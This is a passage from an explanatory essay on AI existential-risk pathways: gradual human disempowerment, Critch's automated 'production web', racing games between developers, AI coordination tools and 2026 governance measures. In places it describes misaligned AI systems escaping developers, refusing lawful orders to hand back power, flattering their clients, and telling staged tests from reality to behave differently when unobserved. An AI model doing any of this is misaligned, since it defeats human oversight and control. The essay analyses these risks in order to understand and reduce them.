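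Retired people are another counterexample. They do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because so many of them vote. Votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But retired people live among younger people who staff the government, love their parents and expect to grow old themselves. Nobody knows whether votes would offer the same protection if almost no one worked.

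### How losses could spread

Kulveit and colleagues point out that these systems can also influence one another in harmful ways, although people usually expect them to correct one another, as when a government regulates an industry. For decades, tobacco companies used their money to shape laws and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing workers could do the same, and each success would give them more money for the next campaign.

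Attempts to repair one system can also weaken another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. This solves the immediate economic problem, but citizens now depend on the state for food and rent, which gives the government power over them. They also lose influence over the government because they no longer fund it.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, adds a stage before AI systems compete with people directly, in which teams of people and AI assistants will probably compete with people who work alone. If team members accept an assistant's judgements without much thought and still outcompete people who work alone, the values that shape important work could shift while people remain in every job.

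Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. Real societies also have strikes, political movements and public revulsion, which can slow or redirect a technology. This is a good reason to doubt that the process would run smoothly, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that resistance would weaken as people became less necessary. The dispute is partly about timing, since a backlash is much more likely to work while employers and governments still need the people who are angry.

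### Collapse after many smaller harms

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a related "accumulative" hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She compares this to climate change, where no single emission matters much. She contrasts it with the usual "decisive" hypothesis, in which a superintelligent system causes an abrupt event that destroys humanity or its prospects.

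Her main example is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids. Society might survive any one of these problems, but together they leave it with little capacity to absorb another shock.

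Kasirzadeh's route starts like the gradual one and ends like the accident pathway. It requires a trigger and a collapse, whereas the process Kulveit and colleagues describe could leave every power station running. Her example is useful mainly as a warning against dismissing harms because each is survivable on its own. It does not explain why the survivors of the collapse could not rebuild.

### Critch's automated firms

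Andrew Critch, one of the two researchers who classified ways AI might kill everyone, had described a purely economic route in a 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. The story goes roughly like this:

1. Software becomes able to manage staff and make business decisions, and companies that don't use it fall behind.
2. Highly automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with one another. Critch calls this network a "production web".
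3. The companies replace nearly all their workers, with generous retirement packages, and sell people excellent goods at very low prices.
4. Regulators can no longer follow what the companies are doing. They also struggle to bring a legal case, because competition law looks for harm to consumers and consumers are doing well.
5. People eventually realise that the companies are not serving their long-term interests, but by then they depend on them too much to shut them down.
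6. The companies use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate instead of being left behind. The outcome stays the same because competition rewards whoever automates next. In one version, countries with strict rules have to loosen them or lose business to other countries. Making one company or one AI system safe would therefore not be enough to change the outcome.

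Critics asked why companies that served their shareholders would pursue production for its own sake. Critch answered that organisations with no aim beyond acquiring resources tend to outcompete those that also value something else, such as people having good relationships with their children. But a company could earn as much as possible and then let its owners spend the money on whatever they value. For the scenario to end in extinction, the owners must either have lost control of the money or not care what happens to everyone else.

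### Davidson's objections

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-enabled coups*, makes a similar point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes. He accepts that people may stop earning wages, but he argues that some will still own land, shares and data centres, and that they can use AI to invest their wealth as skilfully as any AI system could. If AI systems earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to people. Davidson expects economic power to become very concentrated but to remain with humans.

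To see what this objection depends on, suppose that people own 90% of the world's wealth and AI-run organisations that answer to nobody own the other 10%. Both groups earn 10% a year on their wealth. The organisations reinvest everything, while people spend 3% of their wealth each year, so human wealth grows by 7% a year.

| Years from the start | Human share of all wealth | Human wealth compared with the start |
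|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1 times |
| 50 | 69% | 29 times |
| 100 | 36% | 868 times |

In this scenario, people become extremely rich but still lose their majority share of wealth, even though they invest as well as the AI-run organisations do. This relative disempowerment happens only because those organisations hold wealth that belongs to no human. If people owned the organisations, the human share would stay at 100%. Davidson sees no competitive reason for AI systems to own themselves, since an owner can give an AI system complete freedom to make money and still keep the profits.

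Davidson is also sceptical that humans would lose control of culture or the state to AI. AI may produce most culture, but he expects people with money to decide what to consume and others to copy those who are visibly doing well. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments. If their AI systems were aligned, they could ask the systems where events were heading and change the systems' goals. Davidson does not see why these people would let themselves lose power, though he agrees that everyone else might lose theirs.

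Davidson concludes that convincing versions of the story depend either on misalignment or on power concentrating among a few people. He guesses that extreme concentration of power and a catastrophe caused by misalignment are each ten times more likely than a scenario in which developers solve the technical problem of alignment but all humans still lose power. He doubts that mild misalignment would last, because people could assign millions of very fast AI researchers to fix it. He also thinks that letting well-aligned AI make decisions might be good for people, who are often selfish and incompetent.

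Davidson then tries to build the best case against his own view. In his scenario, many companies compete to sell AI that does not seek power but serves its users imperfectly. People prefer flattering systems, adopt beliefs that justify whatever keeps them competitive, and treat warnings as attacks. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use systems that spend over 99% of the value they create on worthless aims. He found this scenario more persuasive than he had expected, but he still thinks such large changes are unlikely. The scenario also includes misalignment, as he had said a convincing one would.

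### Replies on property, culture and institutions

Jan Kulveit replied that much depends on what "aligned" means. He thinks gradual disempowerment could still happen if the word means that a system does roughly what its developer wants and approves of, but he agrees that it would not happen if the word means that a system carries out what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection.

He also argued that relying on property and taxes would make people depend on the state, because an owner keeps her shares only as long as courts and police protect them. Davidson asked why this would matter more than it does today, when property already depends completely on the state. David Duvenaud, who also co-wrote the paper, answered that someone who loses her savings can still work for a living, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. If nobody could earn a wage, everyone would be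 in the pensioner's position.

Duvenaud added that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time, even with good financial advice. That barrier may not last, because private companies can go public, and it restricted AI systems at least as much as people. It is better evidence for Davidson's prediction that wealth will become concentrated than for the claim that everyone will lose power. Duvenaud argued more convincingly that a network of AI-run businesses could disguise its consumption as investment, much as companies already do to reduce their tax bills.

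Kulveit argued that Davidson treats people's preferences as fixed, even though culture largely creates them. He pointed to anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan that influence American politics online, although their owners have very little money. Davidson replied that people would still own the AI systems that produce culture. Duvenaud was unconvinced, because people already own the businesses that produce clickbait and run them for profit.

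Kulveit's most interesting reply is about whom a government's AI would serve. If it served the state as an institution, politicians might approve decisions they had not made and could not judge. If it served the president personally, a republic would become a dictatorship, and officials and citizens would resist. Davidson asked why officials would not notice the first problem and adjust the system's goals, and why a system loyal to the state would ignore the state's formal duty to protect its people. Neither side settled this, and the answer would depend on details such as who may change the system's instructions and whether that person understands what those instructions do.

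David Krueger, a third author, emphasised competition. A leader might accept a century of wealth and power in return for letting an AI system take over afterwards, and rivals might have to accept similar bargains to keep up. He also expects safe systems to perform much worse than unsafe ones. Developers who know how to align AI could therefore still deploy misaligned systems, because safe ones would lose to unsafe competitors. This is a good reply to the claim that owners would simply correct their systems, but it brings misalignment back into the argument.

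Davidson therefore seems right that the pathway is hard to complete without misalignment or a powerful minority. The argument still adds something, because misaligned systems could cause this kind of loss without seeking power, and a minority could end up with all the influence without planning a coup.

### Kings who kept their titles

Kulveit uses the British monarchy to show that formal power can become meaningless. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Medieval kings had a large say in customs duties and could spend the proceeds, but the present king has almost no say in the duties or how the money is spent. People might similarly remain the official rulers of a civilisation that AI systems run.

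A commenter on Davidson's post objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's side fought a civil war against Charles I and beheaded him in 1649, and James II fled abroad in 1688. Later British kings gave up their remaining powers partly because they knew what had happened to monarchs who resisted, including Louis XVI of France. On this reading, it looks more like kings were violently overthrown in a few countries and then surrendered power elsewhere.

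The later history fits Kulveit's use of the analogy better. In 1834 William IV dismissed a government that had a majority in the House of Commons. His new prime minister, Robert Peel, could not win enough votes there, and within five months the king had to take the old prime minister back. No British monarch has dismissed such a government since. There was no war, and the king kept his legal right to choose his ministers, but he could no longer use it against Parliament.

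The monarchy shows that a legal title does not guarantee real power, but it is a weaker guide to how all of humanity might lose power. The king's influence passed to other people, politicians who wanted it and had voters behind them. AI systems that did not seek power would not press for it in the same way, so other people or institutions would have to push for the change, and the people among them might keep some of the influence.

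### Early indicators

The share of income that goes to workers is the most obvious thing to measure. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, workers received 53.0% of the output of American businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) puts this share at 63.9% in early 2000. On a different measure, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. Main Street Independent (2026) reports in *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which that share is below half.

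These figures fit the first stage of the argument, but AI is unlikely to explain most of the fall. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, dates its start to 2001, about two decades before ChatGPT, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Large-scale replacement of workers should also reduce total hours worked, but the Bureau's figures show them growing by 0.4% a year since late 2019. The income that workers did not receive went largely to owners, and International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that corporate profits reached a record share. So far, this looks more like Davidson's concentration of wealth among people than a transfer of wealth to AI.

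AI may be affecting young workers sooner than others. In 2025, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen estimated from American payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs. The same year, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found almost no effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark. The Danish data ended in 2024 and covered workers of all ages, so both studies could be right. Higher interest rates and cuts after the pandemic hiring boom may also explain part of the American fall.

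The clearest evidence that AI is taking over influential work comes from its developers. METR found that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research. But research can speed up without people losing authority over it. People still decide what these companies train and release, and OpenAI's managers twice stopped some of the company's training in 2026.

None of these indicators measures political influence. A graduate who cannot find a job can still vote, and governments may not ignore workers more often when workers' share of income falls. Kulveit and colleagues suggest more direct measures, including the complexity of new laws, the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces, and how much elections still affect outcomes. These measures would also need a baseline from before AI. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and concluded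 that average citizens had almost no independent influence on the results. Other political scientists dispute this finding, but if public influence was already weak then, its weakness today would not be enough to blame AI.

### From reduced influence to permanent loss

The last step is the weakest. People have often regained influence after losing it, and the argument needs a reason why they could not do so again.

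Poland's history shows why people can regain lost influence and why AI might make that harder. In 1980 striking workers founded Solidarity, a trade union that soon had about ten million members. The communist government imposed martial law the next year, but it could not repair the economy without the workers' cooperation, and in 1989 it agreed to partly free elections. Workers whom AI had already replaced could not pressure a government by striking. They might still have votes, property and courts, so their loss of influence would be permanent only if something made those useless too.

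Dependence on AI would probably not be enough to make the loss of human influence permanent. A country that had forgotten how to run its farms and hospitals without AI could not switch the systems off immediately, but it could keep them running while it spent ten years training people, provided the systems did not interfere. Competition is a more durable obstacle. If putting people back in charge made a country poorer and weaker than its rivals, perhaps no country would want to go first. But this obstacle would last only as long as the rivals could not reach an agreement.

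Law could make the loss harder to reverse. Legislators might allow AI systems to own property, or forbid anyone to shut them down without good reason. These laws could be repealed, but they would create rich, well-informed parties with an interest in keeping them. Control of force matters even more. If machines did all the policing and fighting and refused a lawful order to return power to people, citizens would have no obvious remedy. The machines would refuse only if they were misaligned or their commanders wanted to keep power, the two conditions Davidson identified.

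Davidson also thinks the slow pace would help, because people could study the problem and respond as it developed. Kulveit and colleagues are less hopeful, since the harm may be hard to recognise and people would have less power to respond by the time it was obvious. AI advisers might warn people earlier if people wanted honest advisers.

Finally, people could stop wanting to govern themselves. Children who grew up with wise and reliable AI systems might see human government as dangerous, as we would see government by ten-year-olds. If they could still take back control but chose not to, they would not be permanently disempowered under the definition, however little they used their influence, but they would be if the systems had shaped their beliefs so thoroughly that no generation could seriously consider taking it back.

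## Whether better coordination would block the pathways

Competition makes some step in every pathway more likely. It gives developers a reason to release systems before they understand them, or to publish models that anyone can misuse. It pushes companies to operate with less margin for error, and governments to hand decisions to AI because their rivals already have. Coordination means that separate actors reach and keep agreements that serve them better than acting alone. Good coordination could relieve many of these pressures, so arguments for civilisational failure usually include a premise that institutions will respond too late or not at all.

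### A race between two developers

Suppose two companies are competing to build a very capable AI system, and the winner gets a prize worth 100. This number is only illustrative, since nobody has measured the real one. Each company can be careful or rush.

- If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning, and the risk of a disaster is 2%.
- If only one rushes, it wins 90% of the time, and the risk is 10%.
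- If both rush, they have even chances again, and the risk is 20%.

If a disaster happens, neither company gets the prize and each loses 100. When both are careful, each company's expected result is 0.98 × 50 − 0.02 × 100 = 47. The table shows a company's expected result for each combination of choices, for disaster losses of 100 and 1,000 per company.

| This company | Its rival | Result if a disaster costs 100 | Result if a disaster costs 1,000 |
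|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 47 | 29 |
| Rushes | Careful | 71 | −19 |
| Careful | Rushes | −1 | −91 |
| Rushes | Rushes | 20 | −160 |

If a disaster means a loss of 100, each side does better by rushing, whatever its rival does. If the rival is careful, a side can expect 71 from rushing and 47 from being careful. If the rival rushes, it can expect 20 from rushing and −1 from being careful. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides rush, and each can expect 20 instead of the 47 it would expect if both were careful. The risk of a disaster is also ten times as high.

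If each company loses 1,000 in a disaster, it does better by being careful whatever its rival does. Its payoff is 29 rather than −19 if the rival is careful, and −91 rather than −160 if the rival rushes. Neither company then needs a treaty to make it careful. If the loss is between about 310 and 400, each company does best by doing the opposite of its rival. Both then have a reason to start rushing early and appear committed to it, in the hope that the other will choose to be careful.

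The outcome therefore depends on how the companies judge the danger. A company might accept that a disaster would mean a loss of 1,000 but think every risk is a tenth as large. It would then rush, because its options would look almost the same as when the loss is 100.

Political and business leaders disagree widely about the danger. In September 2026, Donald Trump played down the risks of AI shortly before the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, warned about them, according to CNA's *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (2026). Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead (The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026)). In the game, if one company puts the harm at 1,000 and the other puts it at 100, only the second rushes. The risk is then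 10%, compared with 20% when both rush and 2% when both are careful.

The table leaves out everyone who does not own a share of either company. A disaster would harm them too, so a company could judge its own losses correctly and still take far more risk than the public would accept.

It also assumes that losing the race does no harm, although many people fear a rival's victory. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls for slower progress but also warns that not building AI may place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". Suppose a disaster and losing the race each count as −1,000. Rushing is then again the better choice for each side, with a result of −109 instead of −461 against a careful rival, and −560 instead of −901 against one that rushes. Both sides would still do better if both were careful, at −461 each instead of −560. So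 persuading governments that AI is dangerous may not end a race if they fear each other just as much.

### What it takes to keep an agreement

A penalty could deter companies from rushing. When the loss from a disaster is 100, a company gains 24 by rushing against a careful rival, so a penalty above 24 would be enough if inspectors caught every violation. The penalty would have to exceed 48 if they caught half of violations, and 240 if they caught one in ten, which is more than twice the value of the prize. Few courts could collect such a penalty, and none could collect it from a powerful state.

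Arms control shows how much inspection can matter. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's bases, and by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles between them. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because missiles were less useful to the two governments than AI might be, and a trained model is much easier to hide than a missile.

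### How AI could help rivals agree

AI systems able to cause a catastrophe might also be able to help prevent one. In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) argue that AI could help people see dangers coming, agree on a response and carry it out. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* contains the most detailed proposals for helping people agree on a response.

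- **Automated negotiation.** Each party tells an AI delegate what it wants. The delegates talk through a neutral mediator, which can hear secrets from both sides without passing them on. They return with a proposed deal and an explanation of the trade-offs.
- **Automated arbitration.** The parties agree in advance how to interpret their contract. If they fall out, an AI adjudicator collects documents, interviews both sides and gives a reasoned decision. Either side can pay for a second look, and eventually for human judges.
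- **Confidential monitoring.** Two organisations jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on its questions. It searches one organisation's private records, then reports its answers to both and states whether it had good access. The auditor's operators then delete the records.
- **Treaty verification.** AI inspectors could check that a state is keeping its promises without revealing its other secrets. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that sufficiently reliable systems could even enforce parts of a treaty.

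In the racing game, monitoring would raise the chance of catching a cheat, so a smaller penalty would be enough to deter cheating. Arbitration would make the penalty quicker to impose, and negotiation might help the two companies find terms they both preferred to a race.

METR's assessment of Anthropic was a human version of confidential monitoring. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and disclose whether Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether any findings depended on that evidence. But a rival deciding whether to slow down would have had to trust METR's judgement, since Anthropic withheld most of the best evidence. An auditor whose workings both sides could examine might be easier to trust. Human access is improving too, as Anthropic has given outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*).

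### Four premises behind the hope

These proposals would prevent a catastrophe only if the helpful abilities came in time, powerful people used them for this purpose, the tools were trustworthy, and the main obstacle to agreement was not a real conflict of interests.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt point out that small changes in timing could matter a great deal. If a dangerous ability will arrive in 24 months and a protective tool in 27, bringing the tool forward by four months would reverse the order. They think people could speed up popular tools by only weeks or months but neglected ones by years, for example by collecting training data or designing better tests. Anyone can do this alone, whereas delaying a dangerous ability usually requires many people to agree.

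A coordination tool that arrives one month early is of little use if governments need a year to adopt it. Forethought expects diplomats to adopt these tools more slowly than businesses do. This is worrying because the most important agreements may be between states. AI-accelerated research could leave governments even less time.

The premise about powerful people is doubtful for a similar reason. A company in a race decides what its AI systems work on, and it has an obvious reason to choose its own next product. Forethought expects commercial demand to pay for negotiation and arbitration. It is less hopeful about confidential monitoring, which may need a large upfront investment and would mostly benefit other people. Governments or charities would probably have to pay for it.

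Forethought also says that some of the tools are not yet trustworthy. Nobody can provide the security that high-stakes negotiations would need, and AI systems cannot resolve conflicting digital evidence about events in the physical world. An AI delegate might also flatter its client instead of serving the client's interests.

A dishonest organisation could show an AI auditor a complete set of false records. Forethought therefore suggests building systems that can tell whether their surroundings are real or counterfeit. This is close to the skill that makes models hard to test for misalignment. If an auditor were good at recognising staged environments, researchers would find it harder to check how it behaves when it thinks nobody is watching.

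Trust in AI coordination tools matters most for the takeover pathway. If people do not know how to align AI systems, an AI mediator that advises several governments at once could also be misaligned, and it would be well placed to influence all of them. Simpler tools, such as a program that only compares two lists of chips, would carry less of this risk.

Finally, better information helps only if poor information is the problem. A company that rushes because it underestimates the danger might stop when it sees a good forecast. But when the loss from a disaster is 100, both companies in the game can have perfect information and still rush, so they need a way to enforce an agreement. And if a government would rather race than accept any terms its rival would accept, neither forecasts nor inspectors will produce an agreement.

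### When the wrong people coordinate

Tools that help people cooperate also help them conspire. Forethought lists price-fixing, crime rings and coup plots among the possible uses, and worries that AI companies could collude against the rest of society. Coup plotters have always had to worry that one of them would inform the police. Confidential negotiation and monitoring could make it easier for them to find one another and check that everyone was keeping to the plan.

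Tools for making binding promises have their own dangers. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt fear that actors could race to extort one another by making threats they could not take back. Humanity could also bind itself to a decision before it was wise enough to make a good one.

A private agreement among the leading developers to release better models more slowly could look suspicious even if it was well-intentioned, because it would closely resemble a cartel limiting supply to raise prices. The public would need some way to tell a safety agreement from a plan to keep out competitors, so regulators should at least be able to see the terms and check the reasons for them.

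Forethought thinks carefully designed coordination tools would probably do more good than harm, but calls this an open question. One of its arguments is that people will build such tools anyway. The balance of good over harm is likely to be better for tools whose conclusions the public can see. Small groups already find it easier to act together than large ones do, so secret tools could widen that advantage.

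### Whether people would listen to AI advisers

AI advice could also counter gradual disempowerment. Davidson objected that powerful people could ask aligned AI systems where events were heading, and change course if they were about to lose control. People with power usually want to keep it, so this would not require anyone to be unselfish or to reach an agreement with a rival.

Climate policy gives a reason for doubt. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first report in 1990, and annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than half. Governments had excellent advice, but each would have paid for its own cuts while the benefits went to the whole world.

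Governments did better with the ozone layer. In 1987 they agreed in Montreal to phase out the main chemicals destroying it, and every country eventually joined. Fairly few companies made the chemicals, substitutes became available, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. Advanced AI also has few producers, but slowing its development could be very expensive, and nobody has a substitute that offers the same benefits.

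The climate comparison is also a weaker reply to the adviser objection than it looks, because a government that cuts emissions makes a sacrifice mostly for others, while a minister who refuses to give up authority is protecting her own interests. The comparison fits ordinary citizens better, since they would have to organise before they could protect their influence.

People who agree on the danger may still disagree about how to share the gains from avoiding it. When the loss from a disaster is 100, two careful companies can expect a combined 94 and two that rush can expect a combined 40, so an agreement is worth 54 more than a race. A company that was slightly ahead might demand 70 of the 94. Its rival would still be better off with the remaining 24 than with the 20 it expected from a race, but might refuse in the hope of getting more.

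Each side therefore has a reason to exaggerate how willing it is to race. Forethought acknowledges that theorems rule out a mediator that always makes honesty the best policy and still achieves most of the good deals. In the best-known such result, from 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a buyer and a seller who each privately know what a deal is worth to them. They showed that if neither can be sure a worthwhile deal exists, no procedure can guarantee, without outside money, that every worthwhile deal goes through. Aligned advisers could make such failures rarer, but each would still be bargaining for its own client.

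Advice also cannot restore lost bargaining power. An honest adviser could tell a worker exactly how automation had reduced her influence and still have no good option to recommend. Her employer would probably have more and better systems. A government might also forbid her adviser to help people organise against it.

The adviser objection is therefore strong against the claim that all humans would lose power without noticing, since at least some powerful people would ask their advisers the right questions. But advisers would give everyone else much less protection.

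### What governments did in 2026

In 2026, governments reacted to AI faster than they had to many earlier technologies, but few of their measures would change the choices competitors make in a race.

On 9 November, French president Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Developers promised to have mechanisms for shutting down the models they control, including during training and internal use. They also promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, and both groups agreed to improve information sharing about serious incidents.

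*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the declaration, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The French safety organisation CeSIA said the declaration lacked enforcement power. It sets no shared limits on risk and no penalty for rushing, and it lets a company decide that an outside evaluation would not be appropriate. In the racing game, such a promise would not change the payoffs.

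The Paris Call could still become stronger. Stanciuc counted six countries among the first signatories. By 23 November, 18 heads of state and government had signed, according to Macron, who also argued that companies should have to accept its principles before selling in a market (allAfrica (2026)). Such a requirement would give outsiders a reason to join, as the trade restrictions did for the ozone treaty. Sharing incident reports is also easier than slowing down, because a company can warn others about a failure without falling behind its competitors.

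In September, Guterres warned that the world could not afford "a race to the bottom on AI safety" (AsiaOne's *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (2026)). At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, he asked countries to develop a global framework within a year for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would have independent oversight and include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and basic transparency requirements.

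A global agreement within a year would be quick, but AI may advance a lot in that time. If Anthropic's recent pace continued, its models would improve in that year about as much as they previously did in two years. The AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in roughly the same period. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so somebody else will have to persuade governments to finish the work. He has said that the capacity to turn AI into a weapon lies mainly with two countries and a few companies. A framework that those two countries rejected would leave much of the danger unaddressed.

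The United States has shown that a government can stop a leading company from offering a model. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June executive order that called for companies to voluntarily give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

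This is good evidence that governments can act in time, but weaker evidence that they will act well. The administration has refused to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information, so other countries cannot easily tell what would lead it to stop a model. Controls on release do not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research. The Brussels Times reports that in September, Trump brought technology executives together to sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation.

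### What companies promised

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that critics cited this decision when they accused the company of racing to build self-improving AI. Such promises are hard to keep in a race. If a disaster means a loss of 100, a company that stays careful while its rival rushes has an expected payoff of −1, compared with 20 if it also rushes.

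Seven months later, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, and the leaders of some of the largest AI companies joined him (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). In November he revealed that Anthropic had delayed a training run (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). OpenAI also paused some of its training twice. So companies do sometimes slow down voluntarily, but each can decide when to start again.

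Anthropic's safety policy has the same weakness. Its threshold for the pace of progress can serve as a useful warning, but the company wrote the policy and can change it. Cotra explains that, under the version in force since July, the threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause of the acceleration. Early in November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it might soon meet this threshold, and Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that it already had. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

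OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that each company adopt "common limits" on its models and promise not to cross a limit until it has become better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The limits would rely partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and published the company's own loss figures in reply.

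Kaplan also warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, so a company could stay within a loss limit and still make its model much more capable. Outsiders would also have to verify the reported figures. Still, rivals that publish data they once kept secret have begun to give one another the information they need for an agreement.

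### Treaties that count computing power

Many proposals for an international agreement rely on regulating computing power, because advanced chips are easier to find than software. Governments could require a licence for any training run above a certain number of operations, and a common threshold is 10²⁶.

Kaplan writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the growth of capabilities in recent years, which is a problem for such rules. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said that a rule based only on that threshold could fail to cover capable models and had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended a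 threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

A rough calculation shows how many chips inspectors would need to find. Suppose an advanced chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. In 100 days it performs about 3.5 × 10²¹, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 29,000 chips. A run of 10²⁵ needs about 2,900, which are much easier to hide. If better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, then after two years 2,900 chips could do what used to take about 26,000.

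backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum post, draws a pessimistic conclusion for a proposed agreement called Plan A. That plan would make developers share their algorithmic advances publicly, on the assumption that inspectors could watch every group of computers large enough to use them dangerously. If frontier models need less computing power than people thought, secret projects become easier. One reply adds that a pause could not last as long.

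Another reply in the same discussion points out that Kaplan's statement applies to most of Anthropic's models but perhaps not the strongest. If the most dangerous abilities still need more than 10²⁶ operations, a treaty could cover the models that matter most. But nobody outside the companies knows exactly how many operations those abilities need, and the number is likely to fall.

Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers need it to train models, run many copies of them and test new algorithms. A treaty could therefore limit the number of advanced chips in each country and require inspections of how their owners use them. These rules would be harder to evade than a limit on single training runs, but also more intrusive. They would work best if governments adopted them before small groups of chips became dangerous, and lowered the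 limits as algorithms improved.

### What coordination would block on each pathway

Coordination could greatly reduce the risk of takeover by misaligned systems if the main problem is a shortage of time. Developers who trusted one another to be careful could test systems for longer, limit their internal use and wait for better alignment methods. But an agreement would not itself align any system. If nobody found a reliable method, governments would have to keep the agreement in force for as long as dangerous systems were possible. Better algorithms would make cheating easier over that time, and a single successful violation might be enough to lead to a takeover.

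Agreements would block only some forms of deliberate misuse. If all developers kept strong safeguards and all suppliers checked orders for dangerous genetic material, a small group would have far more trouble making a biological weapon. But terrorists would not sign the agreement, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. A treaty between governments would also do little to stop a leader from using AI against his own country. Courts, legislatures and soldiers would have to stop him, and some coordination tools could help him.

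Accidents that spread are the easiest case for coordination, because almost nobody benefits from them. Companies can share reports of near misses, agree on joint emergency halts and avoid all relying on the same model, though they would still face some competitive pressure to cut costs. No agreement can protect against an interaction that nobody has foreseen, so operators would also need to manage the complexity of their systems.

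Coordination would help most against the gradual loss of human influence when competition is the cause. Countries that wanted to keep people in charge could agree to do so together, which would remove the fear of falling behind. They could also agree on taxes that companies could not escape by moving abroad. But an agreement between governments would not help citizens whose leaders benefited from the public's loss of influence. Those citizens would need to win legal protection while employers and governments still depended on their work.

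## How the steps combine into a probability

Researchers often call their estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe "p(doom)". These estimates are hard to compare because people choose different deadlines and, as Axios points out, some mean human extinction while others include collapse or a loss of control over society.

A forecaster estimates the chance that every step in a pathway happens by multiplying together the chance of each step, given that the earlier steps have happened. For example, if a dangerous system has a 50% chance of escaping from its developer and, once it has escaped, a 20% chance of surviving attempts to stop it, the chance of both is 10%.

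### Carlsmith and the superforecasters

Carlsmith estimated his six premises in this way. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same premises to superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting competitions. Carlsmith published their combined answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

| Premise, assuming the earlier ones are true | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
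|---|---|---|
| Powerful planning systems become feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
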